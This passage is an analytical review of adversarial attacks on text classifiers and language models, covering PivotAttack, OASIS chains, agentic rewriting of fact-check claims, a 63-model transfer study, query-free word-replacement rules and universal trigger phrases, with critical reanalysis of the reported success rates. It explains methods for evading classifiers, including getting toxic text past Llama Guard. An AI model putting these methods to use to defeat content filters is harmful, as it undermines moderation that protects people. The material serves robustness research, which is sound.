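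The claim that PivotAttack benefits from interactions between words also calls for some caution. Its successful attacks on the LSTM changed 5.1% of the words on MR, or about one word in a sentence of average length.

### PivotAttack's results by architecture

Liang and colleagues allowed 100 queries per text. The table shows the success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets. The Yahoo dataset contains questions and answers on ten topics, and its texts average 151 words. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 are language models with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters respectively. The "zero-shot" models work from instructions in their prompts. Liang and colleagues trained the "fine-tuned" models further on labelled texts.

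| Target | Yelp | MR | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 12.9% (93.6%) | 51.5% (76.5%) | 44.5% (71.1%) |
| LSTM | 16.8% (94.6%) | 50.6% (78.0%) | 42.3% (73.7%) |
| BERT | 9.7% (96.5%) | 47.5% (85.0%) | 39.7% (79.1%) |
| DistilBERT | 8.6% (96.3%) | 33.5% (97.6%) | 37.1% (78.9%) |
| ALBERT | 11.7% (93.2%) | 39.4% (93.0%) | 41.0% (78.3%) |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 39.8% (81.7%) | 62.2% (71.5%) | 88.7% (19.6%) |
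| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 16.1% (89.0%) | 44.1% (79.7%) | 93.5% (23.7%) |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.9% (98.3%) | 32.1% (97.0%) | 46.2% (64.0%) |

The models' ranking changes with the dataset, although the CNN and the LSTM look easier to fool than the BERT family. On SST-2, another set of film-review sentences, ALBERT was the most vulnerable of the five smaller models at 51.1%, compared with 37.8% for the LSTM and 30.6% for BERT.

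A small query budget can greatly reduce an attack's success rate. Liang and colleagues ran Maheshwary and colleagues' genetic attack with 100 queries, and it fooled BERT on only 6.4% of Yelp texts. Its success rate was about 95% in the original test, which had no query limit. PivotAttack was usually the best of the eight attacks compared, though often by only a point or two, and it only tied with HyGloadAttack against BERT on Yelp.

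Clean accuracy may explain part of the pattern. Liang and colleagues do not say whether they left out texts that the target had misclassified before the attack. Every success rate in their classification results is at least as high as the target's original error rate, as we would expect if they counted those texts as successes.

If they did, we can subtract the original errors and divide by clean accuracy. For BERT on MR, this gives (47.5 − 15.0) / 85.0, or 38%. The CNN and the LSTM are at 37%, ALBERT at 35% and DistilBERT at 32%, so most of the difference between the architectures disappears. On Yelp, the LSTM is still higher than the other four, at 12% compared with 5% to 7%.

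### Does low clean accuracy explain the gap for Qwen2.5?

On Yahoo, PivotAttack succeeded on 93.5% of texts against zero-shot Qwen2.5 and on 46.2% against the fine-tuned version. Before the attack, the zero-shot model classified only 23.7% of the texts correctly, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten topics. If the success rate includes texts the model had already misclassified, those texts account for 76.3 of the 93.5 percentage points for the zero-shot model and 36.0 of the 46.2 for the fine-tuned one.

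But a gap remains after the same correction. The attack would have flipped about 73% of the texts that the zero-shot model had classified correctly, compared with 16% for the fine-tuned model. Low accuracy could still be responsible, because a model that is close to guessing gets some texts right by luck, and almost any edit may change those answers.

Chen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PivotAttack, count only texts that the model first classified correctly. They found the reverse on Yahoo, where their attack, OASIS, had a success rate of 51.5% against zero-shot Qwen2.5 and 56.5% against the fine-tuned model. TextHacker, an older attack, fooled the zero-shot model on 93.1% of Yahoo texts in Liang and colleagues' test but on only 14.2% in Chen and colleagues', even though the second test allowed ten times as many queries. The second test's stricter similarity limit might explain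 some of the drop, but the model's original errors probably explain much more. The 93.5% is therefore poor evidence that the zero-shot model is easy to attack or that fine-tuning protects it.

### OASIS: running several attacks in a row

Different attacks succeed on different texts, so OASIS runs three of them in a fixed order. Each starts from the original text and uses what remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. Chen and colleagues chose the order by testing possible chains on 100 MR texts against BERT, looking for high success with few changed words. They selected HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker, and used this chain on all the other targets.

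Choosing three of seven attacks in order gives only 210 possible chains. Chen and colleagues say testing them all would be impractical, but their genetic search, which tests 30 chains in each of ten generations, could require about 300 tests.

| Target | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 52.3% | 60.3% | 79.8% | 85.2% |
| LSTM | 38.7% | 42.5% | 66.1% | 89.3% |
| DistilBERT | 44.8% | 36.8% | 61.2% | 75.1% |
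| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 48.7% | 60.4% | 51.5% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 42.0% | 41.2% | 56.5% | 64.2% |

Against most targets, the chain does only slightly better than its first member, HQA-Attack. HQA-Attack alone fooled the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on 55.8% of Yahoo texts, less than a point below the chain. Against the zero-shot version, it succeeded on only 18.7% of Yahoo texts, while VIWHard reached 38.5%. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of model the target is therefore gains more from a chain than the average improvement suggests.

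Running attacks in a bad order can lower their success rate. When Chen and colleagues ran VIWHard first, then HQA-Attack and TextHoaxer, the success rate against the fine-tuned model on Yahoo was 27.3%, about half of what HQA-Attack achieved alone. VIWHard may have used up most of the shared query budget, though the paper doesn't report how many queries each attack used.

### How old the tested language models are

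These studies used older language models. Llama 2 and this version of Vicuna date from mid-2023, about three years before LBA appeared in July 2026. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, and Gemma 3 in March 2025. The Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 versions were among the smallest in their families. The results are therefore weak evidence of how newer or much larger models would respond to the same attacks.

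In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) tested larger systems with only ten label-only queries per text. These systems search for evidence and then judge whether a political claim is true. In the attack, one copy of GPT-4o rewrites the whole claim, and a second copy uses the failed attempts to improve the instructions for the next one. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of claims against a system built on GPT-4o mini, 30.4% against one built on Qwen2-VL-72B and 20.0% against Perplexity's Sonar. Without the second copy, the rates were 35.9%, 20.1% and 14.6%. Much of the success therefore came from rewriting whole sentences rather than learning from the labels.

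An attacker can change more by rewriting a text than by replacing single words, and the successful rewrites often added words such as "reportedly" and "potentially". These words can change the correct answer, since a false claim may well become true if it says only that something "reportedly" happened. GPT-4o checked that each rewrite kept the core assertion, but Bethany and colleagues did not have people judge the final texts.

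*DecisionRobust* tests a newer target, version 1.13.0 of Jev, though its attacks include score-based methods such as TextFooler. On the four datasets where it compares eight ways of editing text, the Charmer attack caused the most errors, even after a check that the original label still applied. Charmer needs repeated queries, so part of its advantage may come from a larger search. On all 16 groups of texts, the combined attacks caused more errors than ordinary paraphrasing did, counting only texts whose original label still applied, so Jev's errors were not just a reaction to unfamiliar wording.

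## A study of 63 models: how often an evasion of one fools another

An attacker who can't query the target depends entirely on transfer. The tests described so far measured transfer among three or four models, too few to show which differences between models stop an adversarial example from working. Yuan and colleagues measured it among 63 models, in a study first released in 2020 as *Generating Universal Language Adversarial Examples by Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability* and published in November 2021 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. The study is still a standard reference on the question, and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) opens its discussion of text attacks with it. But the newest models in the 63-model study, RoBERTa and ALBERT, date from 2019, so its transfer rates describe an older generation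 of classifiers.

### The models and the attacks

Sixty of the models are LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs and CNNs, which Yuan and colleagues built in every combination of these settings:

- **Depth:** one, two or four layers, and also six for the CNNs.
- **Tokenization:** whole words, single characters, or both together.
- **Word vectors:** for the word-level models, either random starting values or one of three published sets (GloVe, word2vec and fastText). The models that read both words and characters use ELMo, a pre-trained network that gives a word different vectors in different sentences.

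The 63 models are 18 LSTMs, 18 bidirectional LSTMs, 24 CNNs and the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. All were trained to classify AG News items and MR film-review sentences.

Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts on each source model, then tested 500 of the altered texts that fooled it on the other models. They did this with two attacks, both of which use the source model's scores and replace words with WordNet synonyms of the same part of speech.

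PWWS, which Shuhuai Ren and colleagues introduced in 2019, ranks each word by its importance multiplied by the largest drop in score that replacing it with a synonym can cause. It then replaces the words in that order until the label changes.

The genetic attack, which Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps a population of altered texts. In each round it favours the texts with the lowest score for the correct label, mixes their words and replaces more words at random. The original version also used a language model to reject words that didn't fit the context. Yuan and colleagues switched this filter off because it removed 65% of the candidates on average, so their altered texts may read less naturally than the original attack's.

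In a separate test on AG News that allowed changes to at most 30% of the words, PWWS fooled BERT on only 33.2% of texts, compared with 64.1% for an LSTM and 76.1% for a CNN. At that rate, 1,000 attacks on BERT would yield about 330 successes, fewer than the 500 the transfer test needed, so that test presumably allowed more changes.

### The base transfer rate

Some models make more mistakes than others on any altered text, so a high transfer rate may reflect a weak target rather than similarity between source and target. To correct for this, Yuan and colleagues trained two copies of each target with the same settings but different random starting values. They made adversarial examples against one copy and tested them on the other. The share that the second copy misclassified is the target's base transfer rate.

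The gap is |r(s, t) − b(t)|, where r(s, t) is the transfer rate from source s to target t and b(t) is the target's base rate. If an LSTM misclassifies 45% of the examples made against its copy and 34% of those made against a CNN, the gap is 11 points. If a weaker LSTM misclassifies 60% and 49%, the gap is still 11 points, although the CNN's examples fool the weaker model far more often. The subtraction also removes most of the errors the target would have made without an attack, because both rates include them.

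Because the gap is measured as an absolute value, a source whose examples transfer better than the copy's adds as much to the average as one whose examples transfer worse.

### Tokenization mattered most

The results for a single source give an idea of the pattern. Yuan and colleagues made adversarial examples against a word-level CNN with four layers and word2vec vectors. These are the shares that some of the other models misclassified:

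| Target | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| A second copy of the same CNN | 67% |
| The same CNN with two layers | 69% |
| The same CNN with one layer | 58% |
| The same CNN with fastText vectors | 64% |
| The same CNN with GloVe vectors | 51% |
| A bidirectional LSTM with the same depth and vectors | 41% |
| A character-level CNN with four layers | 22% |
| ALBERT | 21% |
| RoBERTa | 15% |
| BERT | 12% |

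The study ranked the four factors by changing one at a time and averaging the gaps over the models. The next table gives these averages in percentage points.

| Factor changed | AG News, PWWS | AG News, genetic | MR, PWWS | MR, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Depth | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

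The order is the same in all four columns, but under the genetic attack most of the gaps are tiny, about the size that random sampling alone would produce. Two sets of 500 examples with the same true transfer rate would still differ in measured rate by about 1.5 points on average when the true rate is 10%, and by about 2.5 points when it is 40%. Only the tokenization gaps are clearly larger than that. The ranking therefore matters a good deal to an attacker who uses PWWS but very little to one who uses the genetic attack.

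Yuan and colleagues suggest that the genetic attack's random replacements keep it from exploiting the quirks of one model. They also point out that its examples don't transfer much better than those of PWWS, because PWWS has higher base rates. Low base rates alone would shrink the gaps, because if a target misclassifies only 10% of the examples made against its own copy, its rate on examples made against another model can't be more than 10 points lower.

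The effect of tokenization under PWWS may come largely from rare words. In one AG News item, Yuan and colleagues replaced the word "Storage" with each of eight alternatives and measured the effect on 21 models. Five of the alternatives, including "entrepot" and "storehouse", had exactly the same effect as one another on each of the 12 word-level models. This would happen if none of the five were in the vocabulary and each model treated them all as the same unknown word. Such a replacement would transfer among word-level models for the same reason that DeepWordBug's misspellings do, and might work less well on character-level or word-piece models.

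### Transfer between the architectures

For each pair of architectures, Yuan and colleagues also averaged the transfer rates over all pairs of models. The table shows these averages on AG News, with sources in rows and targets in columns. The figures presumably describe PWWS, because the differences are too large to come from the genetic attack. "BERT" covers BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

| Made against | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | CNN | BERT |
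|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that transfer is not symmetric, which is true mainly of pairs that include BERT. Examples made against BERT fooled the CNNs about twice as often as the reverse (34.8% compared with 16.9%), while the rates between LSTMs and CNNs were almost the same in both directions.

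The BERT models were still vulnerable to examples made against their own family, misclassifying 39.6% of them, not far below the 44.8% for LSTMs and 44.2% for CNNs. An attacker who expects a BERT target would therefore do much better with a BERT surrogate than with an LSTM or a CNN.

The 39.6% figure is less reliable than the others because the family has only three models, which give at most nine pairs, compared with 324 for the LSTMs. If Yuan and colleagues included pairs of copies, some of the nine shared their pre-trained weights. Two copies of BERT normally start from the same 110 million parameters, whereas two LSTMs with random vectors have only their training texts in common. Shared pre-training seems to help transfer a great deal, as the average rate among models that use ELMo was 67.9%, the highest for any group.

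### Is it the transformer that makes BERT hard to fool?

The architecture table doesn't isolate the effect of BERT's architecture, because BERT also differs from the other models in pre-training and tokenization, and the study has no word-level BERT and no BERT without pre-training. Among the other 60 models, it was possible to change the architecture alone, so the 19.7-point gap comes mostly from comparing CNNs with LSTMs.

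A comparison by tokenization offers some clues. The first row and column cover word-level models with random starting vectors.

| Made against | Word-level | Character-level | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 45.7% | 21.4% | 31.5% | 16.6% |
| Character-level | 26.1% | 38.6% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| ELMo | 40.6% | 25.6% | 67.9% | 21.6% |
| BERT | 34.8% | 32.8% | 40.8% | 39.6% |

The character-level models are ordinary LSTMs and CNNs without pre-training, yet they misclassified only 21.4% of the examples made against word-level models, compared with 16.6% for BERT. Changing the tokenization can therefore produce most of the drop from 45.7% without a transformer. This makes architecture a doubtful explanation for BERT's result, though it doesn't prove that tokenization is the cause, since word pieces are not characters.

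Yuan and colleagues also say that pre-trained models resist transfer better, even if only their word vectors are pre-trained, but their figures barely support this for word vectors. Averaged over all sources, models with random vectors misclassified 41.5% of the examples, compared with 41.3% for word2vec, 41.2% for fastText and 38.4% for GloVe. The models with ELMo resisted examples from word-level sources better, but they also take characters as input.

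Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT is more resistant because it spreads its "attention" over more words, so changing a few of them has little effect. Here "attention" means how far the log-likelihood of the correct label (the logarithm of its probability) falls when an "unknown" marker or a synonym replaces a word. This measure is different from the attention weights inside the transformer.

The evidence is a single news item, which begins with "Storage". Most of the models relied mainly on the words "Storage", "servers" and "HP". Replacing "Storage" with "depot" lowered the log-likelihood of the correct label by as much as 6.38 in one word-level model, which divides the label's probability by about 590. The log-likelihood changed little in the BERT, ELMo and character-level models, but it also fell by 0.06 or less in four of the 12 word-level models.

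Small drops can also occur when a model gives a label a probability close to 1. Losing some evidence may then not visibly change the score, even if the model relies on only a few words. Distinguishing the two causes would require replacing several words at once in many texts and measuring how many replacements it takes to change each model's predicted label.

### Do examples made against BERT transfer worse?

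Yuan and colleagues report that BERT's examples transfer slightly worse than those of other models. Jin and colleagues concluded the opposite with TextFooler, but their own figures gave this little support. The 63-model tables don't clearly support either view.

Examples made against BERT fooled CNNs about as often as those made against LSTMs (34.8% and 35.3%) and slightly more often than those made against bidirectional LSTMs (33.7%). They fooled LSTMs more often than examples made against CNNs did. They were also the best outside source against character-level models, at 32.8%, while no other outside source exceeded 25.6%. The claim holds only against word-level targets, where an attacker does better with another word-level model.

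But the transfer rate counts only examples that fooled the surrogate, and BERT is hard to fool. Multiplying PWWS's success rates from the test with the 30% limit by the transfer rates gives a rough estimate of the share of all attacked texts that would fool a CNN. That share is about 12% with BERT as the surrogate (0.332 × 0.348) and about 23% with an LSTM (0.641 × 0.353).

The difficulty of fooling BERT may also raise its transfer rate. The few texts that do fool it are probably the easiest to disturb or the most heavily altered, and either would make them more likely to fool other models too.

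### SemAttack: better transfer from an LSTM to BERT

In *SemAttack*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) found a large asymmetry in the other direction. On Yelp reviews, texts designed to fool an LSTM also fooled BERT in up to 81.2% of cases, while those designed to fool BERT also fooled the LSTM in 28.5% to 36.0%.

SemAttack is a white-box attack on the source model. It uses gradients to shift the word vectors towards a wrong label, while a penalty keeps the shift small. It then replaces each word with the permitted alternative closest to the shifted vector and repeats this for up to 100 rounds. The alternatives can be typos, WordNet synonyms, or words with similar BERT vectors in the same context. In the table, BERT-ATTACK is a score-based attack that uses a BERT model to suggest replacements.

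| Attack | LSTM to BERT | BERT to LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 43.9% | 31.9% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 33.5% | 28.5% |
| SemAttack, typos | 32.5% | 34.6% |
| SemAttack, WordNet | 62.0% | 35.6% |
| SemAttack, BERT vectors | 81.2% | 36.0% |
| SemAttack, all three | 79.8% | 31.0% |

The asymmetry depends on the attack. It is large with WordNet synonyms and BERT vectors, but disappears with typos.

Several differences in design help explain why this result is so unlike that of Yuan and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' LSTM has a self-attention layer, which weighs the words before the final decision, and it was harder for SemAttack to fool than BERT was. With replacements from BERT vectors, SemAttack had to change 15.1% of the words to fool the LSTM but only 4.7% to fool BERT. A text with three times as many changes is more likely to fool any model.

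The task also inflates the rates. Wang and colleagues asked the models to predict one of five star ratings, and the LSTM misclassified 29.5% of the unaltered reviews. Their formula counts every altered text that gets a wrong label. If they kept reviews the LSTM had already misclassified, its ordinary errors could account for most of the 28.5% to 36.0%.

A second version of the attack gives a cleaner comparison because it succeeds only if the target assigns a chosen rating at the opposite end of the scale, which should rarely happen through ordinary mistakes. With BERT vectors, the success rate was 74.3% from the LSTM to BERT and 35.5% from BERT to the LSTM. The asymmetry is therefore probably real, although the texts made against the LSTM again had about twice as many of their words changed (23.2% compared with 11.1%).

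The heavier changes may also have altered the reviews' meaning. Readers chose the correct rating over the attacker's for 93.9% of the altered Yelp reviews, but the reviews in that test were apparently written to fool BERT and had far fewer changes.

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples made against a more robust model transfer better, which could reconcile their results with those of Yuan and colleagues. BERT was the harder model to fool in Yuan and colleagues' tests and the LSTM in Wang and colleagues', and in both cases examples transferred better from the harder model to the easier one than the reverse. *Adversary for Social Good* (2023), which alters texts to hide their writers' gender, age or location, tested four recurrent and convolutional models and found that examples made against the more complex ones also tended to transfer better. None of these studies held the number of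 changed words constant, so these examples may have transferred better because they were more heavily edited.

Wang and colleagues also tested texts made against BERT on two larger transformers, DeBERTa Large and DeBERTa XXLarge-v2, using SNLI, a task based on pairs of sentences. SemAttack's typos fooled DeBERTa Large in 88.1% of cases and XXLarge-v2 in 90.5%, so the larger version was no safer. These rates are more than twice the 39.6% that Yuan and colleagues found within the BERT family, but the sentence to be judged in SNLI has only about seven words, and changing one of them can alter the correct answer, as with TextFooler. The typos had also fooled BERT on only 21.2% of texts, so the high transfer rate may apply to a small group of easy cases.

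### Later tests

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the 63-model design with newer classifiers. *TF-Attack* (2024) notes a lack of in-depth research into making adversarial text examples transfer better, and in 2026 Liu and colleagues could still list only a few transfer attacks on text. *Exploring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis from Texas A&M University-Kingsville, is the closest in aim. It compared five attacks across several models and found "moderate transferability" for examples written by large language models.

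Smaller tests support parts of the older result. In *LimeAttack* (2023), altered MR texts from a label-only attack on BERT cut a CNN's accuracy from 80.7% to 58.5% and an LSTM's from 78.0% to 58.4%. Each model misclassified about 42% of the altered texts, including those it would have got wrong anyway. Yuan and colleagues found a somewhat lower rate, 35% to 36%, for attacks transferred from BERT to CNNs and LSTMs on AG News, where ordinary errors are rarer.

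*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) supports the finding that adversarial examples work best against models similar to the one used to create them. When the attacker used an LSTM to decide which words mattered most, the LSTM filter lost more accuracy than any other. But with two other ways of scoring words, the filters that lost the most included a transformer and DistilBERT, so transformers were not always the hardest to fool.

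In a test on a larger model, transfer differed a good deal between datasets. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) used a white-box method to create adversarial examples against BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, then tried them on Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that Meta built on a large language model. It counted only texts that Llama Guard had first classified correctly, which excludes the ordinary errors that complicate Yuan and colleagues' rates. Transfer was 8% to 15% on ToxiGen, a set of texts about demographic groups, and 1.8% to 3.1% on Jigsaw, a set of online comments.

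The paper concludes that transfer depends on the dataset and not on the architecture, but it tested only one target, so it can't rule out an effect of architecture. The transfer rate on Jigsaw was low because Llama Guard's categories don't cover merely rude comments. It recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic comments before the attack, which left the attacker few correct decisions to overturn. On the toxic texts in ToxiGen, the transfer rate was 31% to 42%, so an average over toxic and harmless texts can greatly understate how often an attack gets hate speech past the filter.

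## Word-replacement rules and trigger phrases that need no queries

An adversarial example may exploit a fault that only one model has, so a text that fools several different models is more likely to fool a model the attacker has never seen. Yuan and colleagues therefore looked for a small group of surrogates that together cover the weaknesses of the other models in their 63-model study. They turned the group's errors into a list of word replacements that an attacker can apply without querying the target.

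### Choosing the surrogates

There are about 68 million ways to choose six models from 63, so Yuan and colleagues used a genetic search. It scores each candidate group S by its fitness:

f(S) = (1/|T|) · Σₜ maxₛ minₐ r(s, t, a)

T is the pool of models, and r(s, t, a) is the transfer rate from surrogate s to target t under attack a. For each target, the formula rates every other model in the group as a surrogate, using the attack that transfers worse, and takes the highest rate. It then averages these rates over all targets.

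The formula gives a higher fitness to surrogates that complement each other. Suppose surrogate A's examples fool three targets at rates of 60%, 50% and 15%, and surrogate B's fool them at 30%, 20% and 40%. The pair's fitness is (60 + 50 + 40) / 3 = 50%, although B alone would average 30%.

The search begins with random groups of models. In each round, it picks two groups using their fitness, merges them and draws a new group of the same size from the merged set. It may also swap one member for another model from the pool. The search uses transfer rates between single models, so it needs no new attacks, but fitness is only an estimate of how well examples made against the whole group will transfer.

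Yuan and colleagues attacked the finished group by averaging its members' logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) and running PWWS or the genetic attack on the average. In most cases, the resulting examples transferred better than those from groups that a senior researcher had picked by hand. Using more than six models improved transfer only slightly. For PWWS on AG News, the best group of six contained three word-level models, two models that use ELMo, and RoBERTa.

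### Turning errors into rules

Each rule has the form "for this class, replace this word with that one". Its priority, or salience, is the average effect of the replacement on the group's scores. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take a training text with the label y and replace one word with a permitted synonym.
2. Add the fall in the group's score for y to the rise in its scores for all the other labels.
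3. Repeat this for every training text with the label y that contains the word, and average the results.

One of the rules for positive film reviews replaces "brilliant" with "brainy". With two invented sentences and invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Sentence | Score for "positive" | Score for "negative" | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A brilliant cast lifts a thin script." | 3.0 → 1.2 | −1.0 → 0.4 | 1.8 + 1.4 = 3.2 |
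| "The ending is brilliant." | 4.0 → 3.4 | −2.0 → −1.6 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |

If these were the only two positive training texts with "brilliant", the rule's salience would be (3.2 + 1.0) / 2 = 2.1.

To alter a new text, the attacker applies rules in descending order of their salience for the text's correct label, up to a limit. The attacker has to know the correct label, which is usually easy; a spammer, for example, knows that a message is spam.

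Without queries, the attacker can't tell when the label has flipped, so the procedure keeps replacing words until it reaches a limit, which Yuan and colleagues set at 30% of the words. That is six words in a typical MR sentence and about 13 in an AG News item. PWWS can stop at the first flip, so texts altered by the rules probably contain more changes.

### Success without queries

The table gives attack success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets. The association rules, explained below, come from word counts alone. The LSTM, the CNN and BERT are each a single representative model.

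| Dataset | Target | Group's rules | Association rules | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | All 63 models | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% (176) | 82.4% (381) |
| AG News | LSTM | 75.9% | 45.1% | 64.1% (176) | 80.7% (368) |
| AG News | CNN | 75.1% | 39.7% | 76.1% (175) | 88.7% (317) |
| AG News | BERT | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% (178) | 65.5% (498) |
| MR | All 63 models | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% (98) | 95.8% (131) |
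| MR | LSTM | 95.3% | 87.3% | 95.2% (97) | 97.4% (104) |
| MR | CNN | 89.1% | 84.3% | 93.5% (97) | 96.6% (100) |
| MR | BERT | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% (98) | 92.8% (167) |

On AG News, the fixed list of rules fooled the CNN and BERT as often as PWWS did, and the LSTM more often, even though PWWS could see each target's scores. But PWWS is a weak attack on BERT. The genetic attack fooled BERT twice as often on AG News, and in 92.8% of cases on MR, so doing without queries lowers an attacker's success rate most when the target is BERT.

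The setting also favoured the rules, because Yuan and colleagues derived them from the same standard training sets used to train all 63 models. An outside attacker would seldom have the target's own training data.

The method worked on three models that had played no part in creating the rules. Yuan and colleagues built a new set of rules for SNLI and tested it on ESIM, Decomposable Attention and the transformer XLNet. The success rates were 72.4%, 73.8% and 68.4%, within about two points of TextFooler's, which needed around 24 queries per text. XLNet was almost as easy to fool as the other two, so BERT's advantage on AG News and MR doesn't extend to every transformer and task. However, these three models were still trained on the same SNLI data.

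### What word counts alone can do

Yuan and colleagues made the association rules without any neural network. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word appears with a label than it would by chance:

PMI(w, z) = log [p(w, z) / (p(w) · p(z))]

Here p(w, z) is the probability that a word is w and occurs in a text labelled z, and the other two terms are the separate probabilities of w and z. If half the texts are positive and 9 of a word's 10 occurrences are in positive texts, the ratio for "positive" is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. If the word and the label were unrelated, the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0.

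The formula printed by Yuan and colleagues leaves out the logarithm. Their published values go up to 6.478, which is too high with or without the logarithm, because the ratio can't exceed 2 when two labels are equally common. The values may still rank the words correctly if they differ from the true ones only by a consistent rescaling.

The salience of an association rule is how much the replacement lowers pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the correct label plus how much it raises PMI with the other labels. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" lowers the published PMI for "positive" from 6.168 to 0 and raises it for "negative" from 4.109 to 6.478, so the rule's salience is 6.168 + 2.369 ≈ 8.5.

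On AG News, these rules fooled the models on 39.6% of texts, compared with 69.0% for the rules from the surrogate group. Simple word counts therefore caused more than half as many errors as a method that uses six trained models. On MR, they caused 90% as many. The gap on AG News suggests that much of the models' weakness there comes from something word counts don't capture, such as how the models combine words in context.

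But changing 30% of the words in any way would cause some errors. In the random-replacement test by Jin and colleagues, which changed fewer words, BERT misclassified about 14% of the AG News texts and 21% of the MR texts that it had originally classified correctly. The association rules' 19.7% against BERT on AG News is barely higher, and they clearly beat random replacement only on MR, at 45.1%.

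PMI also exaggerates the importance of rare words, because a word that occurs once in the training data is always perfectly associated with one label. Many words in the published rules, including "brainy", have the highest possible value for one class and zero for the other. Yuan and colleagues interpret these differences as evidence of bias in the data, but for rare words the differences may only result from a small sample.

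### Is "Chairman Bush" still President Bush?

Yuan and colleagues describe their rules as preserving meaning, but report no test with human readers. The rule that turned "President Bush" into "Chairman Bush" used a synonym in the wrong sense. The University of Colorado's *chairman n*, a dictionary entry linked to WordNet, gives "president" and "chairman" as words for the person who presides over an organisation's meetings. Visual Thesaurus' *president* lists the head of a republic as a separate sense.

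Such mistakes are common in attacks that use WordNet. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in AG News texts to fool BERT. Only 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% matched a different sense of that word. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" would fit but "urge" would not. Chiang and Lee identified the senses with an automatic tool that can make mistakes, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

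Human ratings support the same conclusion. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), workers saw single replacements with a few surrounding words and rated whether the meaning was preserved. Only 13% of PWWS's replacements scored above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree". At that rate, the chance that two replacements in the same text are both acceptable is only 1.7%. By this reasoning, Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful examples from four attacks fail to preserve meaning.

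They also reran PWWS with a minimum word similarity of 0.5, looser than the 0.7 in TextFooler's published description. Its success rate against BERT on AG News fell from 65% to 16%. Yuan and colleagues' rules have no such minimum, so a similar filter might remove many of their successes too.

Other tests were more favorable to the attacks. Judges who compared whole texts for Jin and colleagues rated the similarity of TextFooler's MR examples to the originals at 0.91 out of 1, though Hauser and colleagues suspect that people overlook details when two long texts differ by only a few words. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), which tested another synonym-based attack, annotators judged that a substitution left the sentiment unchanged in 85% of the original texts and 71% of those altered to make the model vulnerable.

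A text can lose some of its meaning and keep its correct label, as the item about "Chairman Bush" does, but in film reviews a small change in meaning can also change the correct label. One rule for negative reviews replaces "excruciating" with "harrowing", which critics often use as praise, and one for positive reviews replaces "average" with "mediocre". A classifier that changes its prediction after such a replacement may be right.

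### Trigger phrases that work on any text

A universal trigger is a fixed phrase that an attacker adds to any text to push the classifier f towards a chosen wrong label ỹ. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for the phrase t that minimises the average loss E[L(ỹ, f(t; x))], where (t; x) is the text x with t in front of it.

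The search for a trigger phrase starts with a neutral phrase such as "the the the", which is placed before each text in a batch. It then computes the gradient of the loss for each word in the phrase and uses these gradients to estimate which vocabulary words would lower the loss most. It tries the best candidates, keeps the most successful phrase and repeats the process with new batches. The search requires full access to the source model, but the attacker can later add the finished phrase to a text and send it to another model without querying that model first.

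Wallace and colleagues' search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" for a bidirectional LSTM trained on SST-2. Adding it to the start of positive reviews lowered the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger lowered accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. The phrase contains no obvious sentiment words because the researchers excluded them, so a reader would still call the reviews positive, though the opening would probably seem odd.

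Wallace and colleagues built triggers for SNLI using ESIM and Decomposable Attention, then tested them on a version of Decomposable Attention that used ELMo vectors. Placing the single word "nobody" before the second sentence cut that model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. They did not use this model in the search, but it shares its basic design with one of the two they did use. "Nobody" may also change what the sentence claims, so some of these errors are debatable.

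The SNLI triggers closely matched accidental patterns in the training data. "Nobody" had the highest PMI of any word with the label "contradiction". Words chosen by PMI alone worked almost as well. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" cut Decomposable Attention's accuracy on the same kind of pair to between 1% and 4%. The link to PMI was weaker in question answering, where triggers built from high-PMI words did little better than inserting the attacker's chosen answer by itself.

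### More natural triggers, and their transfer to BERT

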